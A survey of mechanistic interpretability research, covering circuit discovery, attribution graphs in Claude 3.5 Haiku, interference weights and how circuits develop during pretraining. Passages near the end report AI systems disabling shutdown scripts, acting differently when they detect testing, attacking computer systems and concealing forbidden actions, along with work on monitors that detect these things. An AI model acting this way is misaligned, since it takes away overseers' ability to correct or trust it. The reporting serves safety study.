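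AI agents now also attempt circuit analysis, but the name circuit is a poor test for them because it is so well known that an agent that appears to rediscover it could be remembering it. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) reproduces an answer in which GPT-5 describes the circuit's main classes and lists heads it calls canonical from published work, though it credits the work to Anthropic instead of Redwood Research.

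### Several circuits for one behaviour

A circuit could get a perfect score and still not be the only explanation. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained small networks on simple logical functions so that they could check every candidate explanation. To tell whether exactly one of A and B is true, for example, a network could compute "A or B, but not both" or "A without B, or B without A", which are different algorithms with the same outputs.

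Researchers usually test a proposed algorithm by changing the network's internal activations and checking whether the output responds as the algorithm predicts. In these small networks, such tests did not single out one explanation. Several circuits reproduced the same behaviour, a single circuit could have several interpretations, several algorithms passed the test, and one algorithm could match different parts of the same network.

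*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* looked for the same problem in five language models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The models had to continue a repeated sequence of random words. The researchers varied only how common the words were, using four frequency bands and a mixed control. Three runs of ACDC for each condition in each model produced 75 circuits.

The circuits differed between bands, and those for rarer words were larger. Even so, the models seem to copy rare and common words by the same mechanism. Connections found with one band also worked on the others, and in every model above 70 million parameters, the connections shared by most bands recovered at least 99 per cent of the circuits' performance. The researchers could also swap internal activations between bands without disrupting the copying. Repeated runs on the same band produced different circuits too, so much of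 the variation came from the search for circuits.

A control experiment makes this negative result more convincing. The researchers trained small transformers to copy from the prompt after one cue and to answer from memory after another, and confirmed by ablation that the two rules used different components. The tests that had produced the negative result detected this difference, though they could still have missed specialisation at particular word positions or between features inside a single component.

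The differences were visible only when the researchers kept exactly the connections ACDC had selected. Keeping every outgoing connection from any component with at least one selected connection, as many studies do, raised apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. In Miller and colleagues' tests of the name circuit, moving from whole heads to connections raised the score, so neither way of testing always gives the higher score.

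*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* cites work by Franco and colleagues (2026), who traced a separate circuit for each prompt in the name task. The circuits fell into families according to the sentence template. A given name mover kept its general role across templates but could use entirely different signals. The broad procedure may therefore be more stable than any list of connections. This fits the finding in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) that the same algorithm persists at earlier checkpoints even as individual heads change.

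### Which parts make up one circuit

A circuit's boundary depends on the task researchers choose. Merullo and colleagues (2024, cited in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*) found that in GPT-2 medium the name circuit shares about 78 per cent of its heads with a circuit for identifying the colour of an object. These could be two circuits with common parts, or one general circuit that researchers have examined with two sets of prompts.

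*Slouching Towards Interpretability* (CarolusRenniusVitellius, 2026) argues that this uncertainty is the central problem. Its pseudonymous author used to think that training selects circuits much as natural selection acts on organisms, and that the exact boundaries of circuits were a detail to fill in later. The essay now rejects treating the boundaries as a detail, because the predictions of the comparison with evolution depend heavily on what counts as a circuit and what counts as its environment, and the obvious definitions do not seem consistent.

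The essay tentatively proposes that researchers look for components that training strengthens or weakens together, and treat those as a unit. The intuition is that parts of a circuit "live together, die together". The circuit's boundary would then depend on how the network developed during training rather than on the choice of prompts.

Applying that rule to GPT-2 small could divide the 26 heads differently. Any repetitive text can lead training to strengthen induction heads, whether or not it contains names, so they might belong to a general copying circuit that the name task merely uses. The backup name movers, by contrast, might count as part of the same circuit as the name movers. They do little in the intact model, but if dropout did produce them, training strengthened them because the name movers sometimes failed.

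## Feature circuits in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Wang and colleagues left GPT-2 small's MLPs in place when they traced the name circuit. That made sense for a task whose answer is already in the prompt, but a model that has to recall a fact or add two numbers relies heavily on its MLPs. In March 2025, researchers at Anthropic published two papers on tracing circuits through MLPs. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, then the company's lightweight production model.

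The circuits in these papers connect learned features rather than neurons, because the researchers thought neurons were too polysemantic to use. Cammarata and others now dispute this, but most of the method would also work with neurons.

### Replacing the MLPs

MLPs are hard to trace through because a feature usually involves many neurons, each with its own nonlinear function. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, by Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, avoids this problem by using transcoders. A sparse autoencoder learns to reconstruct the activations it receives, so it can show what an MLP's output contains but not how the MLP produced it. A transcoder is similar, but it learns to predict the MLP's output from the MLP's input.

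Ameisen and colleagues trained a cross-layer transcoder, in which each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. If x_ℓ is the residual stream at layer ℓ, the features there have activations

a_ℓ = JumpReLU(W_enc,ℓ x_ℓ)

JumpReLU sets any value below a learned threshold to zero and leaves the rest unchanged. The predicted MLP output at layer ℓ adds up what the features in that layer and all earlier layers write to it:

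predicted output at ℓ = Σ_{k ≤ ℓ} W_dec,k→ℓ a_k

Training reduces the squared error of these predictions and penalises active features to keep their number low. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features, of which an average of 235 are active on each token. Its normalised error is 21.7 per cent, so it misses a substantial part of what the MLPs do.

Letting a feature write to many layers makes the circuits shorter. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", separate transcoders for each layer produced a chain of seven Copenhagen features, each activating the next. The cross-layer transcoder merged the chain into features in the first layer. But it also hid an interaction between the Copenhagen and Denmark features, which reinforced each other in the layer-by-layer version. If the original model works that way too, the shorter circuit describes it incorrectly.

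The researchers use the term "replacement model" for a model in which the transcoder's predictions replace all the MLPs. For a smaller, 18-layer language model, the replacement chose the same next token as the original on 50 per cent of test prompts. The test included only tokens that the original predicted correctly with less than 80 per cent confidence, so very easy tokens did not inflate the figure.

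The replacement model disagrees with the original half the time, so it is a poor guide to any particular answer. For each prompt they study, the researchers therefore build a local replacement model, which adds the transcoder's error back in at every layer and token. It also fixes the attention patterns, and the factors that rescale the residual stream, at their values in the original model. These changes guarantee that the local model's output matches the original's exactly, so the match is not evidence that the two models reach the answer in the same way.

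### Drawing and testing an attribution graph

Once these quantities are fixed, each active feature has a linear effect on the input to every later feature. An attribution graph records these effects for one prompt. Its nodes are the active features, the prompt's tokens, the error terms and the most likely output tokens. The edge from a source feature s to a target feature t is

A_{s→t} = a_s × w_{s→t}

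In words, the edge is the source's activation multiplied by the effect that one unit of it has on the target's input. To find that effect, the researchers take the vector that the source writes at each layer, follow it along every route through the residual stream and the fixed attention heads, and measure how far it points in the direction the target reads:

w_{s→t} = Σ_ℓ d_{s,ℓ}ᵀ J_ℓ e_t

Here d_{s,ℓ} is the vector that s writes at layer ℓ, e_t is the direction that t reads, and the matrix J_ℓ describes the routes between them. The sum runs from the source's layer to the last layer before the target's.

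Suppose a source with activation 2 writes (0.5, 1) at one layer, attention carries half of that to the target's position, and the target reads the direction (1, 2). Then w is 0.5 × (0.5 × 1 + 1 × 2) = 1.25, and the edge is 2 × 1.25 = 2.5. If the target's other edges add up to 0.5, its total input is 3. With a threshold of 2, the target is active and its activation is 3. Without the source, its input would be 0.5, which is below the threshold, so its activation would be 0. Removing an edge of 2.5 therefore lowers the activation by 3, even though the edges add up exactly to the target's input.

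Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so the researchers prune the graph. They ignore the signs of the edges, convert the edges into each node to proportions, and multiply the proportions along every path. If a Dallas feature supplied 60 per cent of the input to a Texas feature, which supplied 50 per cent of the input to a feature promoting "Austin", which supplied 40 per cent of the input to the "Austin" logit, that path would have a strength of 0.12. With P as the matrix of proportions, the total over paths of every length is

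P + P² + P³ + … = (I − P)⁻¹ − I

where I is the identity matrix. Removing the nodes with little total influence on the output typically cuts their number by a factor of ten and the share of behaviour explained by 20 per cent. The pruned graph often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges. Researchers then group related features by hand into "supernodes", because no automatic method they tried could make all the groupings they needed.

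A graph made this way describes the local replacement model, so it provides only hypotheses about the original model. To test them, Lindsey and colleagues change a group of features inside the original model, often by setting their activations to a negative multiple of the usual values, and check whether other features and the output respond as the graph predicts. Because the procedure holds activations fixed up to a chosen layer, some of the predicted effects on earlier features are certain to appear. They therefore treat changes in the model's output as the most important evidence.

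In wider tests, the influence of one feature on another, as calculated from the graph, had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of ablating the earlier feature. When Ameisen and colleagues made the same change in the local replacement model and the original, the effects one layer later had a cosine similarity of about 0.8. The discrepancies grew considerably over further layers, so the graphs are more reliable for effects across a few layers than across many.

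### The capital of the state containing Dallas

Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It could reach this answer by identifying the state as Texas and then recalling the capital of Texas, or by using a memorised link between Dallas and Austin. A list of active features isn't enough to tell which method the model uses, since the Texas features might be active merely because the sentence mentions Dallas, without contributing to the answer.

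In the attribution graph, Dallas features activate Texas features, and features for the word "capital" activate features that promote the names of capitals. Both routes lead to features that promote "Austin". The graph also contains a shortcut that bypasses Texas, so the model appears to use the shortcut and the path through Texas at once.

The interventions fit this account. When Lindsey and colleagues inhibited the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened, the features promoting capitals hardly changed, and the model named other state capitals. When they inhibited the features promoting capitals, the model gave answers that were not capitals.

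For a more specific test, the researchers ran the same sentence with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas" and identified the features for California. Then, on the Dallas prompt, they inhibited the Texas features and activated the California ones, and the model answered "Sacramento". Similar swaps worked for other places, although features for places other than US states sometimes had to be activated more strongly.

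A memorised link from Dallas to Austin can't explain this result, because the prompt still contained "Dallas" and did not mention California. Later parts of the model must have used the features for the state to find a capital. But the experiment doesn't measure how much the memorised link and the route through the state each contributed to the original answer. Setting feature activations below zero may also put the model in states it never reaches by itself, as mean ablation can.

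Tracing connections can also show when a model chooses a word. The researchers gave it the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and asked for a rhyming couplet. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" became active at the line break, before the model wrote the second line, which ended in "rabbit". Suppressing these features and activating one for "green" changed the probability of the final word, but only when the researchers did so at the line break. They found planned words in about half of the poems they examined. In the others, the model may not have planned, or the transcoder may have lacked a feature for the planned word.

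### How the model adds 36 and 59

Arithmetic gives researchers an unusual advantage, because they can run every two-digit problem and see exactly when a feature is active. On "calc: 36+59=", the graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku has several parallel routes. In the route that determines the last digit, features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 activate a feature for that pair, which promotes sums ending in 5. Another route uses the numbers' approximate sizes to estimate a sum of about 92. Features in the last layers combine the two results to produce 95.

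The model needs features for pairs of digits as an intermediate step between reading the numbers and representing their sum. This is because a single feature adds a contribution from each number and compares the total with a threshold. Suppose one feature had to be active for every pair of numbers that sums to 5, including 1 + 4 and 2 + 3. The pairs 1 + 3 and 2 + 4 use the same four contributions, so their combined total is the same. If 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 are both above the threshold, then 1 + 3 or 2 + 4 must be as well, and the feature would also be active for a sum of 4 or 6.

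Ameisen and colleagues at first mislabelled the feature for 6 and 9 as a feature for sums ending in 5, because of the text that came after the points where it was active in ordinary examples. They corrected the mistake by testing the feature on all the addition problems. They expect such mistakes to be more common for features for less clear-cut matters, such as refusing a request.

Inhibiting the features for the final 6 disrupted the last-digit route and left the rough-size route mostly intact. The model then answered 98 with high confidence, as if it had added 9 to 9 in the last place. The researchers caution against reading too much into that digit, since inhibiting the final 9 gave 91 instead of the 92 that 6 plus 6 would suggest. Inhibiting the rough-size features weakened the features for the final sum but did not affect the last-digit route.

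When Lindsey and colleagues asked the model how it had reached 95, it said it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens, as taught in schools. The graph shows a different procedure. An incomplete graph could have missed a carrying step, but the interventions confirm that the model relies on a rough estimate of the whole sum, which the school method doesn't use. A model learns to explain addition from explanations people have written, and this process doesn't require its explanation to match how it adds internally.

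### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The examples they published are successes, and they believe that even in these they captured only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved.

Error nodes sometimes hide the important steps. An error node feeds into other nodes but has no inputs of its own, so a trace that reaches one has to stop. In one case, the model refused a request, written in scrambled text, for password-stealing software. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace where the refusal came from.

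Because the attention patterns are fixed, the graphs also don't explain why the model attends to particular tokens. For the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the graph shows that the earlier "Sally" promotes another "Sally". It doesn't show that the model attended to "Sally" because "Aunt" came just before it, the main thing an induction circuit explains. On a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph traces the answer "B" back to the letter B in the prompt but doesn't show how the model picked out 1945. In July 2025, Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread* published a method that explains attention patterns through interactions between features and adds these interactions to the graphs.

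The graphs also omit inactive features, although a model's answer may depend on one part suppressing another. For example, the researchers found features for being unable to answer, which features for well-known people suppress. The model answers a question about Michael Jordan partly because his name suppresses those features. The researchers found this by comparing the prompt with one about an invented person, Michael Batkin. There are tens of millions of inactive features, so researchers need a comparison like this to know which ones to examine.

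A graph also describes only one prompt, and apparently similar prompts may activate different features. Ameisen and colleagues wrote 12 prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature active on all of them. Larger transcoders tend to have more specific features, so using one to reduce the error can make it harder to recognise the same circuit in different prompts.

### Why the weights are hard to read directly

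A description based on weights could avoid the need for a new graph for every prompt. The virtual weight between two features measures how strongly the later one reads what the earlier one writes to the residual stream. It is the same in every context:

V_{s→t} = (Σ_ℓ d_{s,ℓ}) · e_t

The residual stream has far fewer dimensions than there are features, so the features' directions overlap. As a result, almost every pair of features has some virtual weight, including pairs that are never active together. Researchers call a virtual weight an interference weight if it is irrelevant to the model's behaviour or makes that behaviour worse.

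Ameisen and colleagues could interpret the virtual weights for addition because they kept only features that are active on addition problems. For example, features promoting numbers ending in 5 received input from the features for 6 + 9 and 7 + 8. Outside such a narrow domain, many of the largest weights connected features with no clear relation. Favoring pairs of features that are often active together produced more sensible lists of connections, but it can discard real inhibition, because a feature that reliably suppresses another is never active at the same time as it.

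Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, identified particular interference weights in a trained one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters. They replaced its MLP with a transcoder and calculated all of the roughly 331 million virtual weights between tokens, positions, features and output logits.

In the word "ACETYLCHOLINE", the model must predict "E" after "IN". The largest virtual weight directly from "IN" to the output promotes "utions", a token that never follows "IN" in the training data. Whenever this weight affects a prediction, it makes the prediction worse. It does little damage because other parts of the model strongly suppress "utions", but someone who read only the largest weights would mistake it for something the model had learned.

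The researchers scored weights in two ways. A weight's helpfulness is the average rise in loss when they remove it, which is negative for a harmful weight. Its effectiveness estimates how much it changes the output probabilities, whether for better or worse:

effectiveness = ½ × average of Var_p(a)

Here *a* is the list of the weight's contributions to the logits, *p* is the model's probability for each token, and the variance is weighted by *p*. A weight that adds 2 to the logit of a token with a probability of 0.0001 has a variance of about 2² × 0.0001 = 0.0004 and an effectiveness of 0.0002. A weight that adds 1 to the logit of a token with a probability of 0.3 has a variance of 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 and an effectiveness of 0.105, over 500 times as much.

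Sorting the weights from "IN" by effectiveness moved "utions" far down the list and "E" up to second place. Across the whole model, removing the least effective weights first did little harm until most were gone.

| Share of virtual weights kept | Increase in loss |
|---|---|
| 55 per cent | 0.0001 nats |
| 30 per cent | 0.01 nats |
| 15 per cent | 0.07 nats |

Even 15 per cent is about 50 million weights, far more than the number of parameters in the original model. A better way of choosing weights might not reduce the number enough. In a random sample, 47.6 per cent of weights were helpful on average, though many only slightly. Turner and colleagues estimate that preserving 90 per cent of the total helpfulness would take about 8 million weights (2.4 per cent), and preserving 99 per cent would take about 45 million (13.6 per cent). These estimates do not account for how the weights interact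 when many are removed together.

Removing interference is therefore not enough to make even a one-layer model easy to interpret. Turner and colleagues suspect that the solution is to find a different set of components that needs fewer connections for the same computation. Some of their transcoder's features were polysemantic, so part of the density of connections may come from their tools rather than the model.

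### Training a model to have small circuits

In *Weight Sparse Transformers Have Interpretable Circuits*, Gao and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI tried to avoid the problem by keeping most of the weights at zero during training. If a neuron has 1,000 inputs and 99 per cent of their weights are zero, a researcher has ten connections to explain instead of 1,000. Gao and colleagues then pruned the trained model to isolate a small circuit for each task.

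According to Turner and colleagues' summary of the results, making the weights sparser made the circuits easier to interpret but the model less capable, while making the model larger improved this trade-off. A developer who wanted readable circuits would therefore have to accept a weaker model or pay for a bigger one. The circuits also belong to a specially trained model, so they can't directly explain a decision by a system such as Claude. And a small circuit need not be faithful, as the earlier results on a nonsensical task showed.

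### Google DeepMind and Anthropic change course

On 1 December 2025, Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team announced that it had stopped aiming for complete reverse engineering. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) say they now choose problems that matter for the safety of advanced AI and try the simplest methods first. They measure progress on proxy tasks, objective tests on current models that stand in for the real goal.

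The team's main evidence came from sparse autoencoders, which they had spent much of 2024 studying. They had made the reconstructions more accurate but could not tell how much a given improvement mattered. Tests on practical tasks were more informative. The team had predicted that classifiers built from a few interpretable features would cope better with unfamiliar data, but this was mostly false. They still consider sparse autoencoders useful for finding things nobody thought to look for.

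They also point to an audit by Lindsey's team at Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had shown no misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's existing tests, but it was good at recognising that it was being tested. When the auditors subtracted a direction associated with this recognition from the model's activations, misaligned behaviour appeared in about 8 per cent of cases. This simple technique requires no circuit, and sparse autoencoders did no better.

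In another case, the DeepMind team investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would shut it down. The model's written reasoning suggested that conflicting instructions had confused it. Once the prompt made clear that shutdown took priority over the task, the model always complied. The team did not need access to the model's internals for this investigation.

These examples show that partial understanding can be useful and that methods that take little effort are sometimes enough. They are weaker evidence about whether full reverse engineering is possible. Nanda and colleagues say it still seems far out of reach, but that more time and investment might change this and such work should not stop. Robert Wiblin, summarising an interview with Nanda, says more bluntly that the most ambitious vision is "probably dead".

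Anthropic's interpretability team announced a similar change on 3 December 2026. According to Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, the team had mainly pursued a long-term plan to understand models fully by breaking them into components and describing how these interact. It now gives priority to work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. A complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, but Lindsey also gives reasons that have more to do with changes in the models:

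- Models increasingly solve problems without writing out their reasoning, so reading the text they produce may reveal less. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than earlier Claude models.
- AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to conceal forbidden actions. Investigators need to find out what led to such behaviour.

The team's newer tools often translate a model's internal state into text. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) trained one copy of a model to describe an activation in words and another to reconstruct the activation from the description. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases where the model believed it was being tested but its output didn't mention it. Anthropic now runs monitors based on such tools in production, though Lindsey says they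 are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

A description of an activation can reveal that a model represents Texas, but it doesn't show whether the model derived Texas from Dallas or used it to reach Austin. The training behind these descriptions also rewards accurate reconstruction but doesn't directly reward true explanations, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked important findings with other methods. Descriptions checked this way may be enough for an auditor who only needs to know whether a model suspects it is being tested, but predicting how the model will behave in a new situation may require understanding the mechanism.

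One commenter on the DeepMind post defended open-ended research, arguing that nobody can predict how a fundamental discovery will be useful, and asked how Newton or Darwin could have justified their work by its expected effects. Nanda and colleagues agree that some researchers should work this way, but they think too many already do because such work is attractive. They also think researchers should at least have to justify continuing a project that has no testable result after a few weeks.

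There is more reason to continue if recent failures came from poor tools or badly chosen components, and researchers at Goodfire are pursuing both possibilities. Cammarata proposes using AI agents to run many experiments directly on a network's neurons and circuits. Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, start from the parameters and ask what learned structure they contain and how they produce intelligent behaviour.

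## Known circuits followed through pretraining

Researchers traced the circuits in GPT-2 small and Claude 3.5 Haiku after training had ended, so their results don't show whether the same parts did the same work earlier. Finding out requires checkpoints saved during training. Few developers release these, so most studies use a handful of open models. Pythia, from the research group EleutherAI, comes in ten sizes, each trained on 300 billion tokens in 143,000 steps with 154 checkpoints. OLMo and its mixture-of-experts relative OLMoE trained on far more text, but their first public checkpoints are from later in training.

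### The algorithm outlasts its heads

Tigges and colleagues (2024) followed four tasks through Pythia's training. These were the name task from GPT-2 small, choosing a pronoun to match a name, making a verb agree with its subject, and completing "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year. They measured performance in models with up to 12 billion parameters. In those with up to 2.8 billion, they also used EAP-IG at each checkpoint to find a small circuit that kept at least 80 per cent of the model's performance.

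Models of very different sizes learned each task after similar amounts of text. Induction heads formed soon after 2 billion tokens in most models. Name movers formed between 2 and 8 billion tokens, as the models improved on the name task or just before. Beyond a certain size, larger models learned no faster, and the two largest learned the name task more slowly than some smaller ones. Tigges and colleagues suggest that how fast the heads form limits how fast models learn. The timing fits, but they did not test this by speeding up or delaying the formation of any heads.

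Individual heads then changed roles, though performance on the tasks stayed steady. In the 160-million-parameter model, one head became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped being one at about 30 billion. The main successor head, which promotes "Friday" when given "Thursday", lost that role late in training just as another head took it up.

To see whether the algorithm had changed too, the researchers tested each step of the name circuit with path patching. They identified the heads in each role again at every checkpoint. For example, they measured the effect of the S-inhibition heads' input to the name movers as a share of the effect of all the heads that could feed the name movers. The scores were generally above 50 per cent, and above 70 per cent for the heads that write the answer. They did not shift dramatically when heads changed roles.

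This is good evidence that the model kept using the algorithm found at the end of training. But the tests checked only for that algorithm, so they could have missed a second one developing beside it. They also began only once every type of head had appeared. The tasks are easy enough for small models, and harder tasks might allow several solutions.

### Turnover among induction heads

Xu (2026), in *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, measured how many attention heads change during pretraining and compared Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE 1B-7B. The paper's schedule lists nine checkpoints for each of the first two models and eight for the third. A head counted as an induction head if it gave the correct earlier position at least 50 times the baseline attention on random text containing a repeated token.

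About two-thirds of the final induction heads passed this test within the first 0.3 to 2 per cent of training. Other heads passed it early but later stopped passing. Xu compared the first set of induction heads with the final set by dividing the number of heads in both sets by the number in at least one, and got 0.29 to 0.33. This score can be low even when many of the original heads remain. For example, two sets of four heads with two in common score 2/6, or 0.33, although half the original heads are still in the final set. In OLMo 1B, no head stopped passing, and the score was low only because more heads began passing later.

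In Pythia 1B, ablating the heads that later dropped out lowered accuracy on repeated text by 10.2 percentage points when they first formed, but did no harm at the end of training. In OLMoE, one head's induction score fell from 156 times the baseline to the baseline, but ablating it at the end still lowered accuracy by 3.1 points, when the intact model scored only about 4 to 5 per cent. By then the head attended to the previous copy of the current token, which Xu interprets as an earlier step of the same circuit. A researcher who looked only for the induction pattern would wrongly conclude that this head had left the circuit.

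By contrast, *Mechanistic Data Attribution* found that induction heads in a 14-million-parameter model kept their role throughout training. Turnover may therefore depend on model size, though the studies used different tests.

Xu also computed roughly how many independent directions each head's outputs occupy. For Pythia 1B's strongest induction head, this number jumped from 2.6 to 27 at about 0.5 billion tokens, before the induction pattern first appeared at the 6-billion-token checkpoint. The number also rises for other kinds of head, so researchers can use a rise to detect that a head is specialising but not to predict what it will do.

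### Attention sinks arrive later

The Pythia heads that dropped out had become attention sinks, which are heads that put most of their attention on the first token, whatever it is. *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (2023) found that the last token of a 4,096-token text often gave the first token over half its attention, except in the two bottom layers. Softmax makes a head's attention weights add up to 1, so a head with nothing useful to attend to must still put its attention somewhere. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) supports this explanation with its finding that models with up to a billion parameters developed no sinks when trained with a function whose outputs need not add up to 1 in place of softmax.

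Induction heads and sinks both appear during pretraining, but Xu found that they appear at different times in the OLMo family.

| Milestone | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE 1B-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least three induction heads | 6 billion tokens | 23 billion | 20 billion |
| Sinks are 10 per cent of heads | 6 billion | 264 billion | 41 billion |
| Sinks are 50 per cent of heads | 300 billion | 264 billion | 419 billion |

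Half of the heads had become sinks after 11 times as many tokens as the induction milestone took in OLMo 1B, and 21 times as many in OLMoE. The gap depends on the share of heads used as the threshold, since 10 per cent of OLMoE's heads had become sinks after only twice as many tokens as the induction milestone. OLMoE's induction heads could also have formed well before the first available checkpoint, at 20 billion tokens.

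So few checkpoints also make it hard to tell a sudden change from a steady one. In OLMo 1B, the share of sinks rose from 7 to 70 per cent between checkpoints at 117 and 264 billion tokens. Xu calls this a sharp phase transition, but a steady rise over those 147 billion tokens would give the same two figures. In Pythia 1B, the checkpoints go from 1 billion tokens to 6 billion, so the order of the first two milestones is unknown.

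### When the model prefers the wrong name

Studying a finished circuit reveals least about the period before all its parts exist. *Copying Before Suppression* (Dahiya and Blondin, 2026) examined that period for the name task. At step 2,000, after about 4 billion tokens, Pythia 160M gave the correct name a higher logit than the repeated one in only 31.7 per cent of sentences, below the 50 per cent expected from guessing. Yet its loss on a sample of ordinary text fell steadily, from 3.73 nats at step 1,000 to 2.68 at step 10,000.

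The model gave the repeated name an average probability of 2.4 per cent and the correct name 1.2 per cent, so it was consistently biased towards the wrong name without being confident in it. The average logit difference was −0.75, compared with +3.79 at the end of training.

Dahiya and Blondin's explanation is that copying develops before suppression. Suppose that copying heads put the repeated name 1 logit ahead, and that a suppressing head later lowers it by 5. The logit difference is then −1 before suppression develops and +4 afterwards. Four experiments support this account:

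- **Removing the copying.** The researchers replaced the outputs of selected heads with their averages over sentences without a repeated name. The logit difference rose by 0.80 in the 160M model, 0.29 in the 410M model and 0.38 in the 1B model.
- **Changing the copied name.** They changed only what these heads read at the first mention of the repeated name. The heads' contribution moved towards the substituted name, so they do copy names.
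- **Tracking suppression.** In the 160M model, the head that most strongly suppresses the repeated name at the end of training gave its second mention 0.9 per cent of its attention at step 2,000, and 85 per cent a thousand steps later.
- **Transplanting the suppressing head.** They put that head's final weights into the model from step 2,000. The logit difference rose from −0.75 to +0.85, closing 35 per cent of the gap to the finished model. The same procedure closed 68 per cent in the 410M model and 41 per cent in the 1B model.

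The transplant changed only the head, so the rest of the early model must already have supplied much of what the mature head needs. The remaining gap shows that other components also had to develop. None of the experiments explains why copying comes first.

Overwriting the same location in the network can have opposite effects at different points in training. Overwriting the residual stream at the second mention of the repeated name improved the logit difference by 0.95 at step 2,000 but lowered it by 4.12 at the end of training. Overwriting it with random vectors of the same length had almost the same effects.

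### Parts that exist before the circuit

*Training Dynamics of Contextual N-Grams in Language Models* (Quirke, Heindrich and colleagues, 2023) describes a circuit whose parts formed early but connected slowly, whereas in the name task an important part was missing at first. In Pythia 70M, one neuron is active on German text. Neurons in later layers continue common German sequences of three tokens, and in the finished model they depend on the German neuron.

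The model learned to recognise German and to predict these sequences in the same abrupt change, around checkpoint 10. At that point, ablating the German neuron hardly affected the predictions. The neuron's importance then grew gradually. On German text in general, ablating it raised the loss by 0.4 per cent at checkpoint 20 and by over 10 per cent at checkpoint 100. Quirke and colleagues call the resulting circuit a second-order circuit, one built from components that already worked separately.

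The three-token sequences were chosen because the neuron mattered for them, so they exaggerate how typical the circuit is. The neuron's rising effect on general German text is better evidence that the circuit formed gradually. This counts against the idea that every circuit forms in its own sudden jump, even in a model whose other abilities appeared abruptly.

The purpose of the connection is unclear, since the model's predictions of the sequences barely improved as the connection formed. The researchers speculate that it reduces interference from superposition by keeping the later neurons inactive on text in other languages. Tracking the German neuron alone would suggest that the circuit formed much earlier than it did, because the neuron could identify German long before the later neurons depended on its output.

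### Neurons that stay while heads change

Whether a circuit looks stable also depends on which components researchers count. In *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026) followed verb agreement in Pythia 1B and in ten training runs of the 410M model. The models had to prefer "are" after "The keys to the cabinet" and "is" after "The key to the cabinet". By training step 2,000, the median 410M run preferred the correct verb in both sentences for 96.9 per cent of pairs.

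The heads that carry the subject's grammatical number to the end of the sentence kept changing after that. In Pythia 1B, two heads in layer 15 carried most of this information at first, but by step 18,000 a head in layer 13 had become the most important. None of the 11 runs had the same three leading heads at step 2,000 as at the end.

The neurons lasted longer. For each checkpoint, Yao and colleagues found the smallest group of neurons at the subject that passed a fixed test of necessity and sufficiency. All 21 neurons in Pythia 1B's group at step 18,000 had belonged to a larger group at step 8,000, and 18 were still in the group at the final checkpoint. As the leading head changed, neurons that had sent their signal through the old head began sending it through the new one. The circuit generally needed fewer neurons as training went on, although accuracy did not improve.

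*Time Course MechInterp* (Hakimi, Modarressi and colleagues, 2025) found a similar contrast for factual recall in OLMo-7B by tracing 160 facts, such as the capital of Canada, through 40 checkpoints and the finished model. The number of attention heads involved grew from 113 to 423 out of 1,024. A head that contributed across many words and facts had a 95 per cent chance of keeping that role from one checkpoint to the next, compared with 48 per cent for a head that contributed only to particular answers.

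The answer-specific heads at the last intermediate checkpoint had an overlap of only 0.2 with those in the finished model, but that checkpoint came at 838 billion of about 2,700 billion training tokens, so the model had most of its training still ahead. The MLPs were steadier, but Hakimi and colleagues treated each layer's entire MLP as one component, so changes among its neurons would not show. They also assigned roles to heads by whether an estimated contribution passed a threshold, without ablating the heads, so some apparent changes of role may be small movements across that threshold.

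### Training the same model again

Xu and Hakimi and colleagues studied one run of each model. Another run would start from different random weights and might see the data in a different order, both set by a number called the seed. In *PolyPythias*, Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) trained nine more runs at each of five Pythia sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters. Performance improved at similar times across seeds, except in two 410M runs in which the loss spiked. Individual answers varied more. On two sets of multiple-choice questions, agreement between runs was about halfway between chance and perfect.

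Dahiya and Blondin also found the below-chance period on the name task in all nine additional 160M runs they tested, with an average low point of 27.7 per cent. In two separately trained GPT-2 models, disrupting information about the repetition improved performance early in training, before the suppressing head had any effect. That head differed between the two runs. The order of development therefore seems to generalise better than the identity of the heads, though they established the detailed mechanism only in Pythia.

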